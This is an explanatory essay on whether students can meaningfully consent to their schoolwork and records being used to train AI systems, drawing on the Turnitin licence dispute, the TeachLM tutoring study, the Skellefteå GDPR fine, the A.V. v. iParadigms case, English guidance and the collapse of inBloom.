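# Consent and the use of student data to train AI systems

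## How does student data end up training AI systems?

Student data is information about an identifiable student, or information that a student produces in the course of education. Schools and universities have always kept some of it. It can now also help build AI systems, and software vendors, AI developers, academic researchers and universities all have reasons to use it this way. Students mostly produce this data because they have to, such as when they submit a required essay or do homework on a platform the school chose. People therefore disagree about whether students or their parents must consent before anyone trains a model on the data, and whether their consent counts for much when refusing is awkward or impossible.

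Administrative records are the oldest kind of student data: names, grades, attendance, disability support and disciplinary history. Written work includes essays, exam answers and theses. Activity logs, a by-product of software, record when a student logged in, which page she opened, how long she spent on a question and sometimes every keystroke. Conversations with AI tutors are the newest kind and probably the most revealing, because a student who is stuck will explain what she does not understand and often why. In practice, these kinds of data are collected together. The University of Michigan's *AI Data*, a notice about the AI tools the university provides, lists names, email addresses and roles alongside prompts, uploaded documents and details of each session.

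### What training does with an essay

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. During training, a program gives the model a passage, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough repetitions over an enormous quantity of text, the model can write. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model using a much smaller, more specific set of texts, such as a few thousand essays with their teachers' comments. Each essay has a faint influence on many parameters and is not stored as a file in the model, although models do sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them.

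A model can also process an essay and return comments without being trained on it, in which case its parameters don't change. Much of the argument about student data depends on this difference, but a pupil can't tell from the screen whether an essay will be used for training.

Suppose a school district buys a tool that gives feedback on essays, and each of its 10,000 pupils submits six essays a year. The vendor then receives 60,000 essays a year. Using them to give pupils feedback is service use, which is what the district paid for. It helps pupils, and it helps teachers who have a lot of marking.

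Product improvement begins when the vendor keeps the essays and the comments that teachers accepted or rewrote, and uses them to make the same tool better. It might fine-tune the feedback model on them. It might also make changes that involve no training, such as redesigning a screen where pupils give up. The vendor gets a better product to sell, and later pupils in every district that buys it get better feedback, though the pupils who wrote the essays may have left school by then.

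General model training means that the vendor, or a company to which it passes the essays, trains a model for purposes beyond the school's product, such as a general-purpose chatbot. The developer gains, the vendor gains if it charged for the essays, and the pupils gain about as much as anybody else who uses chatbots. In Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*, Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of the education non-profit Khan Academy, argues that training models on diverse student data would make them less biased. A district whose pupils write in ways that current models handle badly might well want its essays included. Lindsay Weinberg, who studies student surveillance at Purdue University, argues in Inside Higher Ed that firms use student data to save money they would otherwise have to spend on market research and product development.

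### From the classroom to the model

In the simplest case, the data stays within the university, which uses past students' records to fit a model that links grades, attendance and log-ins to dropping out. It then runs the model on current students and sends an adviser to those rated likely to drop out. The help, or unwanted attention, therefore goes to current students rather than to those whose records trained the model. Vendors also sell this service, so a model that looks like the university's own may belong to another organisation.

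Vendors' own systems hold much more student data. Turnitin makes software that checks submitted work for plagiarism and, more recently, for AI-written text. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that it reaches more than 71 million students. In July 2026 the company was about to change its user licence so that it could use student work for "improving or developing AI tools" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *A supplier shouldn’t be able to rewrite who owns students’ essays*). Bodies representing UK universities objected, and Turnitin postponed the change the day before it was due. A notice to University of Sussex staff (Piatt, 2026, *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*) records a 60-day pause and then a commitment to make no changes during the 2026–27 academic year. Turnitin has not dropped the plan, and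 the earliest date for new terms is now 1 September 2027. The University of Southampton decided not to renew its contract, and its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* (2026) gives the company's intention to return to the changes as the reason. In November University College London joined the universities reconsidering their use of the software, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

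Existing contracts already let companies use student work to develop AI, within limits. Turnitin's *5A* (2025), a schedule of data usage rights posted by the University of Ottawa, allows the company to use submissions to provide its services, improve existing products and develop new ones, "including those that leverage artificial intelligence", as long as the use identifies nobody. A later clause narrows this permission considerably by tying these uses to purely statistical data, such as word counts. Turnitin may use submissions to train services containing its AI detector only if the customer, which is the university, has switched the detector on and does not keep its papers in a private repository. The company also may not give submissions to outside AI developers for training, which closes one route to general model training. The university controls the detector and repository settings,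 and students have no setting of their own.

Turnitin denies that it has used student or staff data to develop generative AI or large language models, and says it has "no plans" to use essays that way. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the company also said it "may use anonymised student submissions" to improve its detection and assessment tools. Both statements can be true because a detector is an AI system that does not generate essays. Dickinson, who is hardly neutral as a students' union officer, correctly notes that the denial covers only generative AI, while the proposed terms covered AI tools of any kind.

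### TeachLM

The tutoring company Polygence has trained language models on its students' sessions, whereas the argument about Turnitin is largely about what that company might do under its terms. Polygence matches high-school students with tutors who hold or are pursuing advanced degrees, usually for four to six months, to complete a project such as a research paper or a podcast. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the models. Perczel and Chow are co-founders of Polygence, and Demszky, a Stanford researcher, worked as a consultant.

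Polygence wanted data from real students because the alternatives had worked poorly. It had spent months in 2024 writing increasingly detailed instructions for a tutor built on GPT-4, but the tutor still lectured. Google's LearnLM team had paid contractors to play students and found the results too noisy to train on, though it did better with synthetic dialogues. Polygence had more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring in over 150 subjects. The team took recordings with a separate audio track for each speaker, transcribed them by machine, cleaned up the transcripts with another model, and had people spot-check the results.

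Perczel and colleagues relied on the platform's terms of use and privacy policy for permission, and they excluded participants who had opted out. They also describe consent for every recorded session, which took the form of a notice at the start of each call that it was being recorded. The notice guards against secret recording, but it is weaker as permission for training, because a student who stays on the call has agreed to be recorded and may think the recording is for her to watch later. Perczel and colleagues don't report how many people opted out, so we can't tell whether students knew they could.

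The team anonymised the data on Polygence's own servers before any training, and the outside companies whose platforms it then used were under contract not to train their own models on the data. Most of what the team describes removing is information about the tutors, whose profiles are often public. This includes their identity, education, life experiences and opinions. The team also trained a simulated student, so that it could test tutoring models without recruiting real students. It gave each project a neutral ID and fine-tuned a model on the students' side of the transcripts with that ID in the prompt. The team says this had the effect of "ingraining individual student behavior into the model parameters". To run a test, the team picked ten students, entered the matching IDs, and added details that those students had revealed about themselves in their sessions. Staff then checked that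 the simulated students answered questions about their studies and interests in a style similar to that of the real ones. Even if no names were used, it is odd to call the data anonymous when the aim was a recognisable imitation of a particular teenager.

The training changed how the models behaved. Students spoke about 30% of the words in sessions with human tutors, compared with 5% to 15% with off-the-shelf models. Human tutors averaged 72 words per turn, compared with 150 to 300 for most models, and asked one or two questions at a time, while models asked three or four. The team fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the sessions, and both moved closer to the human tutors on all six of its measures. Student talk time doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. The models also got better at finding out about a student's background before explaining, though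 they were still far from thorough.

These results don't show that anybody learned more. The measures are stand-ins for good teaching, as the team acknowledges, and the automated tests used simulated students. In the human tests, Polygence employees pretended to be students, although the team itself says that even experts impersonate students poorly. TeachLM does show that companies want this data because real sessions contain something about teaching that prompts had failed to supply. It also shows how much can count as product improvement. Students signed up for a human tutor, and their sessions were used to help build an automated one, which the company plans to bring into its own programme.

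### Research collections and sales

Data that students gave to researchers can later be offered for sale as AI training data, a use the students may not have expected. In February 2024 Susan Zhang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, posted a sales message she had received on LinkedIn. According to Gizmodo's *University of Michigan Says It’s Not Selling Student Data to AI Companies*, the message offered 85 hours of recorded lectures, discussion sections and interviews for $15,595 and 829 student papers for $12,595, or both for $25,000, and recommended them for training or tuning large language models. 404 Media downloaded a sample and, in *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours*, identified the vendor as Catalyst Research Alliance. The university replied that it had never put student data up for sale, that the vendor had circulated inaccurate information, and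 that no transaction had taken place. Catalyst took the listing down. The offer was real, but 404 Media's headline went too far, because there is no evidence of a sale.

In *Student Data is the New Oil*, Vee matched the material to two collections that linguists at Michigan had built, one of academic speech and one of student papers. Students had contributed to them with signed consent, in 1997–2000 and 2006–07. On one recording, a researcher goes through the form, explaining that an ethics board had approved the study, that anyone could decline or withdraw afterwards, and that the purpose was to study natural speech for research and teaching. Vee concludes that the researchers did nothing wrong, and it is hard to disagree. The students gave better consent than most people give a website, but they gave it for linguistics, when nobody involved could have foreseen chatbots. The university had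 also long made the collections free to academics, and a dataset shared that way can end up in a model without being sold.

Researchers building newer collections can at least state from the start that the data is for AI. The National Tutoring Observatory, a project of researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, aims to gather and openly release a million teacher–student interactions for developing AI tutors. Developers can also collect student research directly from the public web. Axios notes that funding rules often require universities to post it online.

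### School accounts and personal accounts

In the last and most ordinary route, a teacher with thirty essays to mark pastes them into a chatbot. What the developer may do with them depends largely on which account she used.

Companies that sell products to schools generally promise not to train on what pupils and teachers enter. Axios reported as the 2025–26 school year began that OpenAI does not train on student data from ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, and Google gave a similar assurance for its education-focused models. Khan Academy said that classroom content does not train the general models underneath Khanmigo, its AI tutor, but this does not by itself rule out using that content to improve Khanmigo. Universities pass such promises on to their users. The University of Michigan's *ITS AI Services Privacy Notice*, for example, states that the data users share will not train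 the models it covers.

Microsoft has made the most formal commitment. Its agreement with an academy backed by a teachers' union prohibits it from using student data to train or improve AI models, apart from some safety-related data (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The terms have applied to existing school contracts since 1 November 2026. Microsoft may still "improve products" using de-identified records of how people use its tools, provided that it trains no model on them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic promised not to train on what teachers enter into Claude for Teachers or on the responses they receive.

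When Axios compared them, some consumer versions of ChatGPT and other chatbots, including paid ones, had different policies from the education products, and many teachers were using free chatbots without their district's approval. If a teacher uploads student essays this way, the terms she accepted when she signed up apply instead of the contract her school negotiated, and her students will probably never know. An upload can also be unlawful even if the company promises not to train on the data. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August 2026 that teachers who upload student work to Claude might still breach FERPA, the US law on student records, unless their district has approved it.

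## Can someone who has to attend school freely say no?

In most of the ways student data reaches an AI model, a school, a vendor or a teacher makes the decision, and the student at most clicks to accept it. Even if students were asked for permission, their answer might mean very little, because those who are required to attend school are a captive population, meaning people who cannot leave or refuse an institution without serious consequences.

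The usual reason for asking for consent is autonomy. Jones argues in *Learning analytics and higher education* that people are better able to govern their own lives when they control what others know about them, and that institutions reduce this ability when they hide information or use it to manipulate people. If that is right, a signature matters only as evidence that someone made a decision.

### Six conditions

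Meaningful consent is permission that is informed, specific, free of penalty for refusal, given by someone competent to give it, and revocable. A person can be told something without understanding it, so information and understanding are best treated as separate conditions, making six in all. Suppose the vendor of the essay-feedback tool wants permission to train on pupils' essays.

For consent to be informed, the vendor has to tell pupils who will hold the essays, which models it will train on them, who will use those models and how long it will keep the essays. A short paragraph would be enough, but companies still leave this information out, as Polygence did with its recording notice.

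Making sure that students understand what they are agreeing to is harder. A twelve-year-old can read "we may use your work to train AI" and think a robot will mark her homework. A fair check is whether she can explain in her own words what will happen to her essay if she agrees, what might go wrong (the model might reproduce a passage about her family, for example), and what will happen if she refuses. Many adults would fail this check too, but schools are well placed to help because they already teach children of this age.

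Specific consent requires a separate answer for each use. A box marked "help us improve our services" is not specific enough, because it covers both redesigning a screen and training a chatbot. Permission for one purpose also doesn't extend to a new one, so anyone who wanted to train a chatbot on the Michigan linguists' recordings would have to ask the students again.

A pupil's consent is voluntary if she can refuse without penalty. If her class hands in essays through a tool that works only for pupils who accept its terms, refusing means getting no mark. Smaller penalties also count, such as waiting a week for comments that everyone else gets immediately, or having to explain herself to the teacher.

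Competence, the ability to weigh the decision, grows gradually, but the law mostly has to set a fixed age. A seven-year-old won't judge the matter better than her parents do, but a seventeen-year-old who uses chatbots every day may.

Finally, a pupil must be able to change her mind. The vendor can delete her stored essay and leave it out of the next round of training, but removing its influence from a finished model is much harder. Being able to withdraw consent matters especially for children because they may see things differently when they grow up. *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), England's training material for teachers, quotes a passage on this from the UK's version of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Under it, people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks can have the data removed later, even as adults.

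### Penalties, parents and bundles

Better writing and separate tick-boxes would deal with much of this. Three difficulties would remain, and people often run them together.

A student who refuses may lose her schooling or her standing. A thirty-year-old whose degree depends on submitting work through a platform is in much the same position as a child. Prinsloo and Slade (2016), in *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*, warn that universities may ignore both this imbalance of power and their fiduciary duty to act in students' interests. They doubt that letting students opt in or out is enough, and it isn't if students are penalized for opting out.

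Even if refusing had no drawbacks, there would still be the difficulty that a parent decides for the child. Parents usually know their children and want the best for them, so it is sensible for the law to rely on them, as the United States does for under-13s in COPPA, its children's online privacy law. But the essay belongs to the child, and it may be about the parent. If the parent refuses, it is the child who sits in class as the only pupil without the tool. Asking the parent also doesn't remove the pressure to agree, since parents have their own reasons for staying on good terms with the school that marks their child's work.

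Permission to train AI on a pupil's work also comes bundled with a service she is required to use. Adults accept bundled terms whenever they sign up for an app, but most of them could do without the app. A pupil has to hand in her essay, so whatever she thinks of AI training, she must agree to it to get a mark.

A school could solve any one of these problems without solving the others. If it waited until pupils turned eighteen to ask, they could decide for themselves, but they would still need the mark. If the vendor offered the tool to everybody and asked about training separately, access would no longer be bundled with consent, but a parent would still have to answer for a seven-year-old.

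### What research ethics does with captive people

Researchers faced the question of whether captive people can freely consent long before software vendors did. For decades, American scientists and drug companies tested products on prisoners, many of whom signed consent forms and welcomed the money. The Belmont Report of 1979, the founding statement of US research ethics, observed that respect for prisoners seems to require letting them volunteer, yet prison conditions may subtly push them to do so.

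The federal rules on research with prisoners, which date from 1978, require more than consent. The research must generally concern imprisonment itself or conditions that particularly affect prisoners, or have a reasonable chance of improving the participants' health or well-being. The advantages of taking part must not be so great, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. The risks must be ones that free volunteers would accept. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners so beforehand. The board that reviews the study must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison.

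Under separate rules for children, researchers generally need a parent's permission and the child's assent. Assent means actual agreement, so merely failing to object does not count. One parent's permission can be enough if the risk is minimal or the study may benefit the child directly, but riskier research with no such benefit normally needs permission from both parents. Review boards can waive assent when children are too young to give it, or when the study offers an important health benefit available only through the research.

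Pupils resemble prisoners in some of the ways that matter for consent. They can't leave, and the people asking them for a favour work with the people who control their marks and references. Small privileges can also matter a lot in a classroom. Captive people are a convenient source of data, too. The vendor of the feedback tool gets its essays because pupils have to attend school by law and do the work scheduled for them there.

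The comparison has limits, though. Schools hold children for the children's own benefit, pupils go home at the end of the day, and most have parents who will complain on their behalf. Training on an essay is also much less dangerous than testing a drug. The research rules are less strict for schools than for prisons. They exempt studies of normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings if the study is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required material or the assessment of their teachers. Researchers comparing two ordinary ways of giving feedback on essays might therefore not need anyone's consent under these rules.

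The rules usually wouldn't apply to the vendor either. They cover research that the federal government conducts or supports, and they define research as work that aims at generalisable knowledge. A vendor tuning its own product normally has neither federal funding nor that aim. But the idea that there should be limits on what anyone may ask of people who can't easily refuse, as well as on how they ask, still applies. If we applied the prison rule to schools, a vendor could ask pupils for essays to improve a tool that pupils use, but not to train a general-purpose chatbot.

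### Freely given consent in Skellefteå

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, explain what "freely given" means. A person must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Consent is presumed not to be free if a service requires it unnecessarily, or if a person must give one answer for several operations that call for separate ones. Consent should also not be the legal ground for using data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, especially if the organisation is a public authority. A state school is a public authority, and the imbalance between it and its pupils is very clear.

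In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority applied this test to Anderstorp upper secondary school in the northern town of Skellefteå. The school had used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. A camera filmed them as they entered the classroom, and software compared the pictures with images the school had registered in advance. The municipal board that ran the school estimated that taking attendance took ten minutes of every lesson and that the system would save 17,280 hours a year.

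The board had been fairly careful. According to Datainspektionen's decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the board kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. Guardians received information about the project and gave explicit approval. On paper, pupils could refuse without consequence. Those who didn't want to take part could have their attendance recorded in the old way, and those who did take part could withdraw at any time.

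The authority nevertheless held the consent invalid. It reasoned that whether consent is free depends on the relationship between the two sides as well as on the choice on offer. Pupils depend on the school for their marks, student finance and education, and therefore for their chances of later work or study, and many of them are children. Public law also requires schools to take attendance, and the result matters to pupils because Swedish upper secondary schools must report unexcused absence to the agency that pays student grants. The authority found these pupils too dependent to refuse even though upper secondary school isn't compulsory in Sweden.

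Besides the problem with consent, the authority found that facial recognition was more intrusive than taking attendance required, that no exception allowed the board to process biometric data, and that the board had failed to assess the risks properly or consult the authority first. It fined the board 200,000 kronor, or about €20,000. This was Sweden's first GDPR fine, according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), and was far below the maximum of 10 million kronor for a public body. The board appealed, but the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine in June 2021. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that the court agreed the consent could not count as voluntary.

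Datainspektionen cites a government inquiry which thought that consent could work for some things in schools, such as photographs for a school directory, although one sentence of its decision comes close to ruling out consent by any pupil in Europe to anything. It distinguishes these uses from attendance. The distinction makes sense because a directory photograph is an extra, whereas attendance is a check that the school carries out on the pupil, who may well suspect that refusing makes her look as if she has something to hide.

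Training on essays falls between the two. Like the photograph, it is an extra, because the school can teach and mark without it. But the essays are assessed work, and pupils depend on the school most when it assesses them. A family can also see what is in a photograph and ask the school to take it down, but can do neither with a model. A request for permission to train on an essay would probably fail the Swedish authority's test if it were tied to handing the essay in, but might pass if it were really separate.

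### A click in Virginia

American courts looked at a similar imbalance a decade earlier and reached nearly the opposite result. A.V. v. iParadigms concerned Turnitin, then run by iParadigms, and its storage of essays to catch plagiarism. Although the case was not about training AI, it remains an unusually direct test of whether clicking to accept terms binds a pupil.

Judge Traxler's (2009) appeals court opinion in *A.V. ex rel. Vanderhye v. Iparadigms, LLC* describes a lawsuit by four high-school students against the company that owned Turnitin. Two attended a school in Virginia and two a school in Arizona, and according to their complaint, both schools gave a zero for any assignment not submitted through Turnitin. To submit work, students had to create a profile and click "I Agree" under terms that they could not change and that freed the company from liability for damages. Three of the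 four submitted their essays with a note objecting to Turnitin's keeping them, but Turnitin archived the essays anyway, as the schools had requested. The fourth submitted his paper using a password meant for students in a university course.

The federal district court ruled for the company in March 2008 on two grounds, one of which was that the students had made a binding contract. The students argued that contracts with minors are voidable, which is true in Virginia, but the court replied that they could not keep the benefits of a contract while escaping its burdens. The benefits were their grades and, as Proskauer's *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable* (2009) records, standing to bring the lawsuit. It is hard to justify counting the right to sue over an agreement as one of its benefits.

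The students also argued duress. The court answered that the pressure came from their schools, not Turnitin, and that it wasn't wrongful anyway, because schools "have a right to decide how to monitor and address plagiarism". Their written objections failed too. Samson's summary in *A.V., et al. v. IParadigms, Limited Liability Company* quotes the court's explanation that students could agree or disagree and that "no third option was available".

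The other ground was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. In April 2009 the appeals court upheld the ruling on this ground alone. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *A.V. ex rel. Vanderhye v. iParadigms, L.L.C* summarises it, the court considered the archive transformative because it served to detect plagiarism and had nothing to do with what the essays expressed. The archive didn't compete with the essays in any market either. It might reduce demand from later students hoping to reuse them, but copyright doesn't protect against that. The court declined to decide whether the click had created an enforceable contract. (It also revived the company's claims over the borrowed password, which the lower court had dismissed.)

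The students therefore lost on appeal because Turnitin didn't need their permission, whether or not they had given it. The appeals court left the district court's view of the click in place, as Proskauer points out, but a district court's ruling does not bind other courts. The fair-use holding also doesn't settle whether training a model on student essays is fair use. Turnitin kept the essays to compare them with other essays, whereas a language model learns from their wording and can then write essays of its own.

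Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticised the district court's ruling soon after it appeared. In *Clickthrough Agreement Binding Against Minors*, he accepts that the click formally showed agreement but calls the students' consent "illusory", because they were minors and would fail their courses if they refused. He thinks the court was right that the pressure came from the schools, but that another court might have used that same pressure to find the contract unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

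His criticism seems right about meaningful consent. The court considered the school's compulsion separately from the company's contract, so neither the school nor the company had to answer for the combination. All three difficulties were present, except that no parent was asked, and the students had even written their refusal on the essays. The agreement could not have served as a consent form under the federal research rules, which forbid forms that make people waive their legal rights.

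### Permission in England

Government guidance in England, quoted in *The safe and effective use of AI in education*, now forbids schools and colleges to train generative AI on work that students have created themselves, or to let anyone else do so, without permission, unless a copyright exception applies. The guidance requires permission because students own the copyright in their original work. Permission comes from the student, or from a parent or guardian if the student is too young to give it.

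The training material gives an example much like the feedback tool. A teacher pastes a pupil's work into a language model to get comments on it. If the system learns from what she enters, the pupil's work becomes part of the model, which infringes copyright unless permission has been given. The material treats data protection separately, with its own process, so a school has to deal with both.

Suppliers face a broader rule. In its *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, the Department for Education expects products not to collect, store or share what users enter for commercial purposes, including training, fine-tuning and product improvement, without the copyright owner's permission. So the vendor of the feedback tool would need permission to use this material to improve its own tool, as well as to train a chatbot.

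England thus requires permission that the American courts found either already given or unnecessary. But the requirement rests on copyright, which protects original work, so it covers a pupil's essay but not the record of how long she spent on it or how often she gave up. An earlier version of the guidance, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), suggested that original work would probably include anything that shows working or goes beyond multiple-choice answers. For personal data, the department asks suppliers only to confirm a lawful basis, which need not be consent.

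The guidance is also slightly inconsistent about who must consent. In 2023 it required a parent's permission for pupils under eighteen. The current wording for schools refers to students who are unable to consent because they are minors, which leaves some room for a capable sixteen-year-old to decide. The product standards still set the age at eighteen. Neither document requires a younger child's own agreement, although American research rules generally do.

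A more serious gap is that copyright law has nothing like the GDPR's test for unequal power. A school could put the permission among the routine questions on its enrolment form, and most parents would sign it. The supplier would then have its permission without anyone having made much of a decision.

### Schools compel plenty of things

The best argument against requiring consent is that schools hardly ever ask for it. They make children attend, write essays, sit exams and play sports, and few people think this is wrong because the child didn't agree. If a school can make a pupil write an essay, it seems odd that it would need her permission to use her data in a way that takes none of her time and probably does her no harm.

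The usual reply is that schools may compel children because education benefits them and society. That justifies requiring a pupil to write an essay and to submit it to a feedback tool, since a school may require such a tool much as it requires a textbook. It also fits the district court's reasoning in the Turnitin case, which based the school's right to compel on its own need to deal with plagiarism. But it doesn't obviously extend to training a vendor's model, because the pupil would learn just as much if the vendor deleted her essay after commenting on it.

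The reply is strong against general model training and weaker against product improvement. Teachers have always used one year's mistakes to plan the next year's lessons without asking the earlier pupils for permission. Test-makers put unscored trial questions into real exams, so candidates spend part of a compulsory test helping to develop a later one. Pupils at Maryland's public high schools must do community service to graduate, and that service mostly benefits other people. Pupils also gain from what schools learned from earlier pupils, so it seems fair that they contribute something in turn.

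These examples show that schools may sometimes require pupils to benefit others. But the teacher's better lesson stays in the school, and Maryland defends its service requirement as part of the pupil's own civic education. The trial questions are the closest parallel because a company may well own the test, but the pupils' answers are still used to develop the same kind of exam they are taking. A vendor that improves a feedback tool for the same district can make a similar case. That case is harder to make once the vendor sells the improved tool elsewhere, and very hard once the essays go into a chatbot, because the company got them through the pupils' schooling but is no longer using them for that schooling.

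Training might still be justified without consent. European law recognises other grounds for using personal data, and a legislature might decide that some uses are worth requiring. But someone would have to argue for the use on its merits, and the fact that the child was already in school would not be enough.

### When a captive pupil can say yes

A pupil who has to attend school can still make some choices freely. She can decide whether to join the chess club, for example, because nothing happens to her if she doesn't. Her consent to the use of her data to train AI can be valid in the same way, if she loses nothing by refusing and the request is separate from the service.

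For the feedback tool, this would mean that every pupil gets the same comments at the same speed, whether or not she consents. The vendor would ask about training separately from anything else, preferably after the marks are final. It would seek one consent for improving the tool and another for training anything else. Silence would count as refusal. A parent and the child would both have to agree, though an older teenager might decide alone. Nobody would offer the class a pizza party for a full set of consent forms, for the same reason that researchers may not offer prisoners advantages that would distort their judgement.

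It would also help if the teacher never learned who had refused. In Skellefteå, any pupil who declined the camera presumably had to have her name ticked off while her classmates walked in past it. Refusal is easier to keep private with essays, because the vendor can record each pupil's answer to the consent request itself and leave out the essays of those who said no, so neither the teacher nor classmates need to know.

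## What does the shutdown of inBloom show about consent?

In 2013 the New York State Education Department was preparing to send the records of 2.3 million pupils to inBloom, a shared data platform for American schools, without giving their parents a chance to consent or refuse. A court found nothing unlawful in this, but within weeks of the ruling the state legislature had banned the transfer and inBloom was closing.

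inBloom had $100 million in funding, mainly from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, with the Carnegie Corporation of New York as the other funder. It launched publicly in February 2013 and announced its closure in April 2014. Its purpose was to store school records and share them with learning software. It was not a project to train present-day AI models, and what parents refused was in some ways milder than training.

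### What the platform was for

A school district may keep attendance in one program, test scores in another and special-education plans on paper. Every time it buys a new product, somebody has to connect it to the rest. inBloom offered to store all this data in one place, in a common format. According to *Where inBloom Wilted* (Madda, 2014), a district would upload whatever data it collected and approve the outside applications that could use it. A teacher could then see a pupil's absences, grades and past scores on one dashboard, perhaps with suggested lessons. Small software companies could sell to many districts without rebuilding their products for each, and inBloom's founders hoped this would weaken the big educational publishers.

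Most of this was service use. Slentz (2013) promised in *Education Data Portal Update*, a memo to the state's education board, that inBloom would not use individual pupils' data to develop tools, or give it to vendors for that purpose, unless a district expressly authorised this for its own purposes. Opponents still expected companies to use the data to improve their products. Their invitation to a parents' meeting in Brooklyn warned that companies would get the records "to help them develop and market their 'learning products'". The memo's description of what the contracts allowed did not address the parents' worry about what the platform would make easy.

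### Nine states become three

In January 2013 the project counted nine participating states with over 11 million students: Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina. By May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Student privacy issue arises with national record database*, Kentucky, Georgia and Delaware were saying they had never committed themselves, although New York's April memo lists all three as having signed legal agreements with inBloom.

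Louisiana had already withdrawn its data in April, after parents protested and reports spread that the uploads included Social Security numbers. North Carolina's only pilot district dropped out in August. In November, Jefferson County, the pilot district in Colorado, left after voters elected a new school board majority opposed to the project. Three states had now left in seven months. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts remained, though Massachusetts was still undecided.

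New York had gone much further than the other states, intending to send data on every public school pupil. Illinois let each district decide whether to join, according to testimony from Class Size Matters (2013), the New York advocacy group that led the opposition. A vice-president of New York City's teachers' union told state legislators that she objected to releasing "sensitive, student-identifying data points in 400 categories". That number seems to describe what the platform could hold, because Slentz lists much less as coming from the state: demographic details, parents' contact information, enrolment, programme participation, absences, suspensions, course results and state test scores. Even so, programme participation showed whether a child was entitled to special education, which a family might well want to keep private.

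### Who could refuse in New York

inBloom left notification and opt-out policy to states and districts, and New York gave parents no way to opt out. Leonie Haimson, the founder of Class Size Matters, described the state's reasoning in WNYC's *NYC Parent Sounds Alarm on Student Privacy* (2013). She reported that a department spokesman had said that "when parents register a child for school they give up" the right to keep the child's information private. Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) reprinted remarks in which a New York City education official confirmed that state guidelines had "no provision for parents to opt their children out". Haimson's blog, NYC Public School Parents, says that parents who sent opt-out letters anyway got no reply at first. The education commissioner eventually wrote back to about 800 petitioners but did not mention inBloom by name.

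Districts had slightly more choice. By the end of 2013, about 40 of the state's 693 districts had formally asked to leave, even if it meant losing their money from Race to the Top, a federal grant programme whose funds New York had tied to participation. According to Haimson, officials told these districts that they could refuse the dashboards but their pupils' data would still go to inBloom.

In November 2013 a dozen New York City parents and guardians sued the department. *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom* (Herold, 2014) reports that the plaintiffs wanted the court to cancel the agreement, order the destruction of any data already sent, and forbid the disclosure of identifiable information without parental consent. Justice Thomas Breslin dismissed the case in a decision dated 5 February 2014.

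Breslin relied on an exception in the state's Personal Privacy Protection Law, which allows an agency to disclose personal information to a contractor if this is necessary for the agency's official duties. He held that the department had chosen an outside company to carry out its duty to promote education and supervise schools, had a reasonable basis for its choice, and had taken steps to protect the data. Because the law authorised the disclosure, he wrote, "permission of the parents is not required" (quoted in EdSurge, 2014). The department also said it was complying with FERPA, which lets schools share records with some vendors without consent.

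Haimson called the court's reasoning circular in NYC Public School Parents' *Justice denied!* (2014). She argued that the court treated the disclosure as necessary because the department said it was doing its duty, so a law meant to restrict disclosure restricted nothing. She pointed out that no other state was handing over its entire record system, and questioned why New York had to. She also calculated that the dashboards might run for only four months of the school year, from September to December 2014. Even if the state's federal funding was extended, inBloom would start charging in January 2015, and the department might have no budget to pay. Her objection has force because "reasonable basis" is a much lower standard than "necessary". By her account, the court did not independently judge whether the data had any educational value. The lawsuit did prompt the department to file a privacy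 impact statement, which she says the law had required for over thirty years.

After the court declined to block the data sharing, the legislature did so through a clause in the state budget, approved in March 2014. The clause prohibits the department from giving student information to any "shared learning infrastructure service provider", meaning an organisation that collects student records under an agreement with the department and supplies them to dashboard companies. According to the New York State Senate's *Release of student information to certain entities*, the ban also covers de-identified data, and the department had to make sure that providers deleted any data they already held.

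The clause lets districts, but not parents, opt out of the dashboards. In 2013 the state Assembly had passed one bill to stop vendors passing on data without parental consent and another to let parents opt out of sharing with third parties, but the Senate had not passed either. So the budget ended the transfer for every pupil in New York but gave parents no say over future transfers.

inBloom announced that it was closing on 21 April.

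### Bad communication or a reasonable refusal?

In his closing letter, inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, blamed misunderstandings and "generalized public concerns about data misuse" (printed in full in Herold, 2014, *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns*). Haimson replied in Class Size Matters' *On inBloom’s demise* that parents had understood well enough. She argued that inBloom had never given a convincing reason to accept the risks and had ignored the need to notify parents or ask for their consent.

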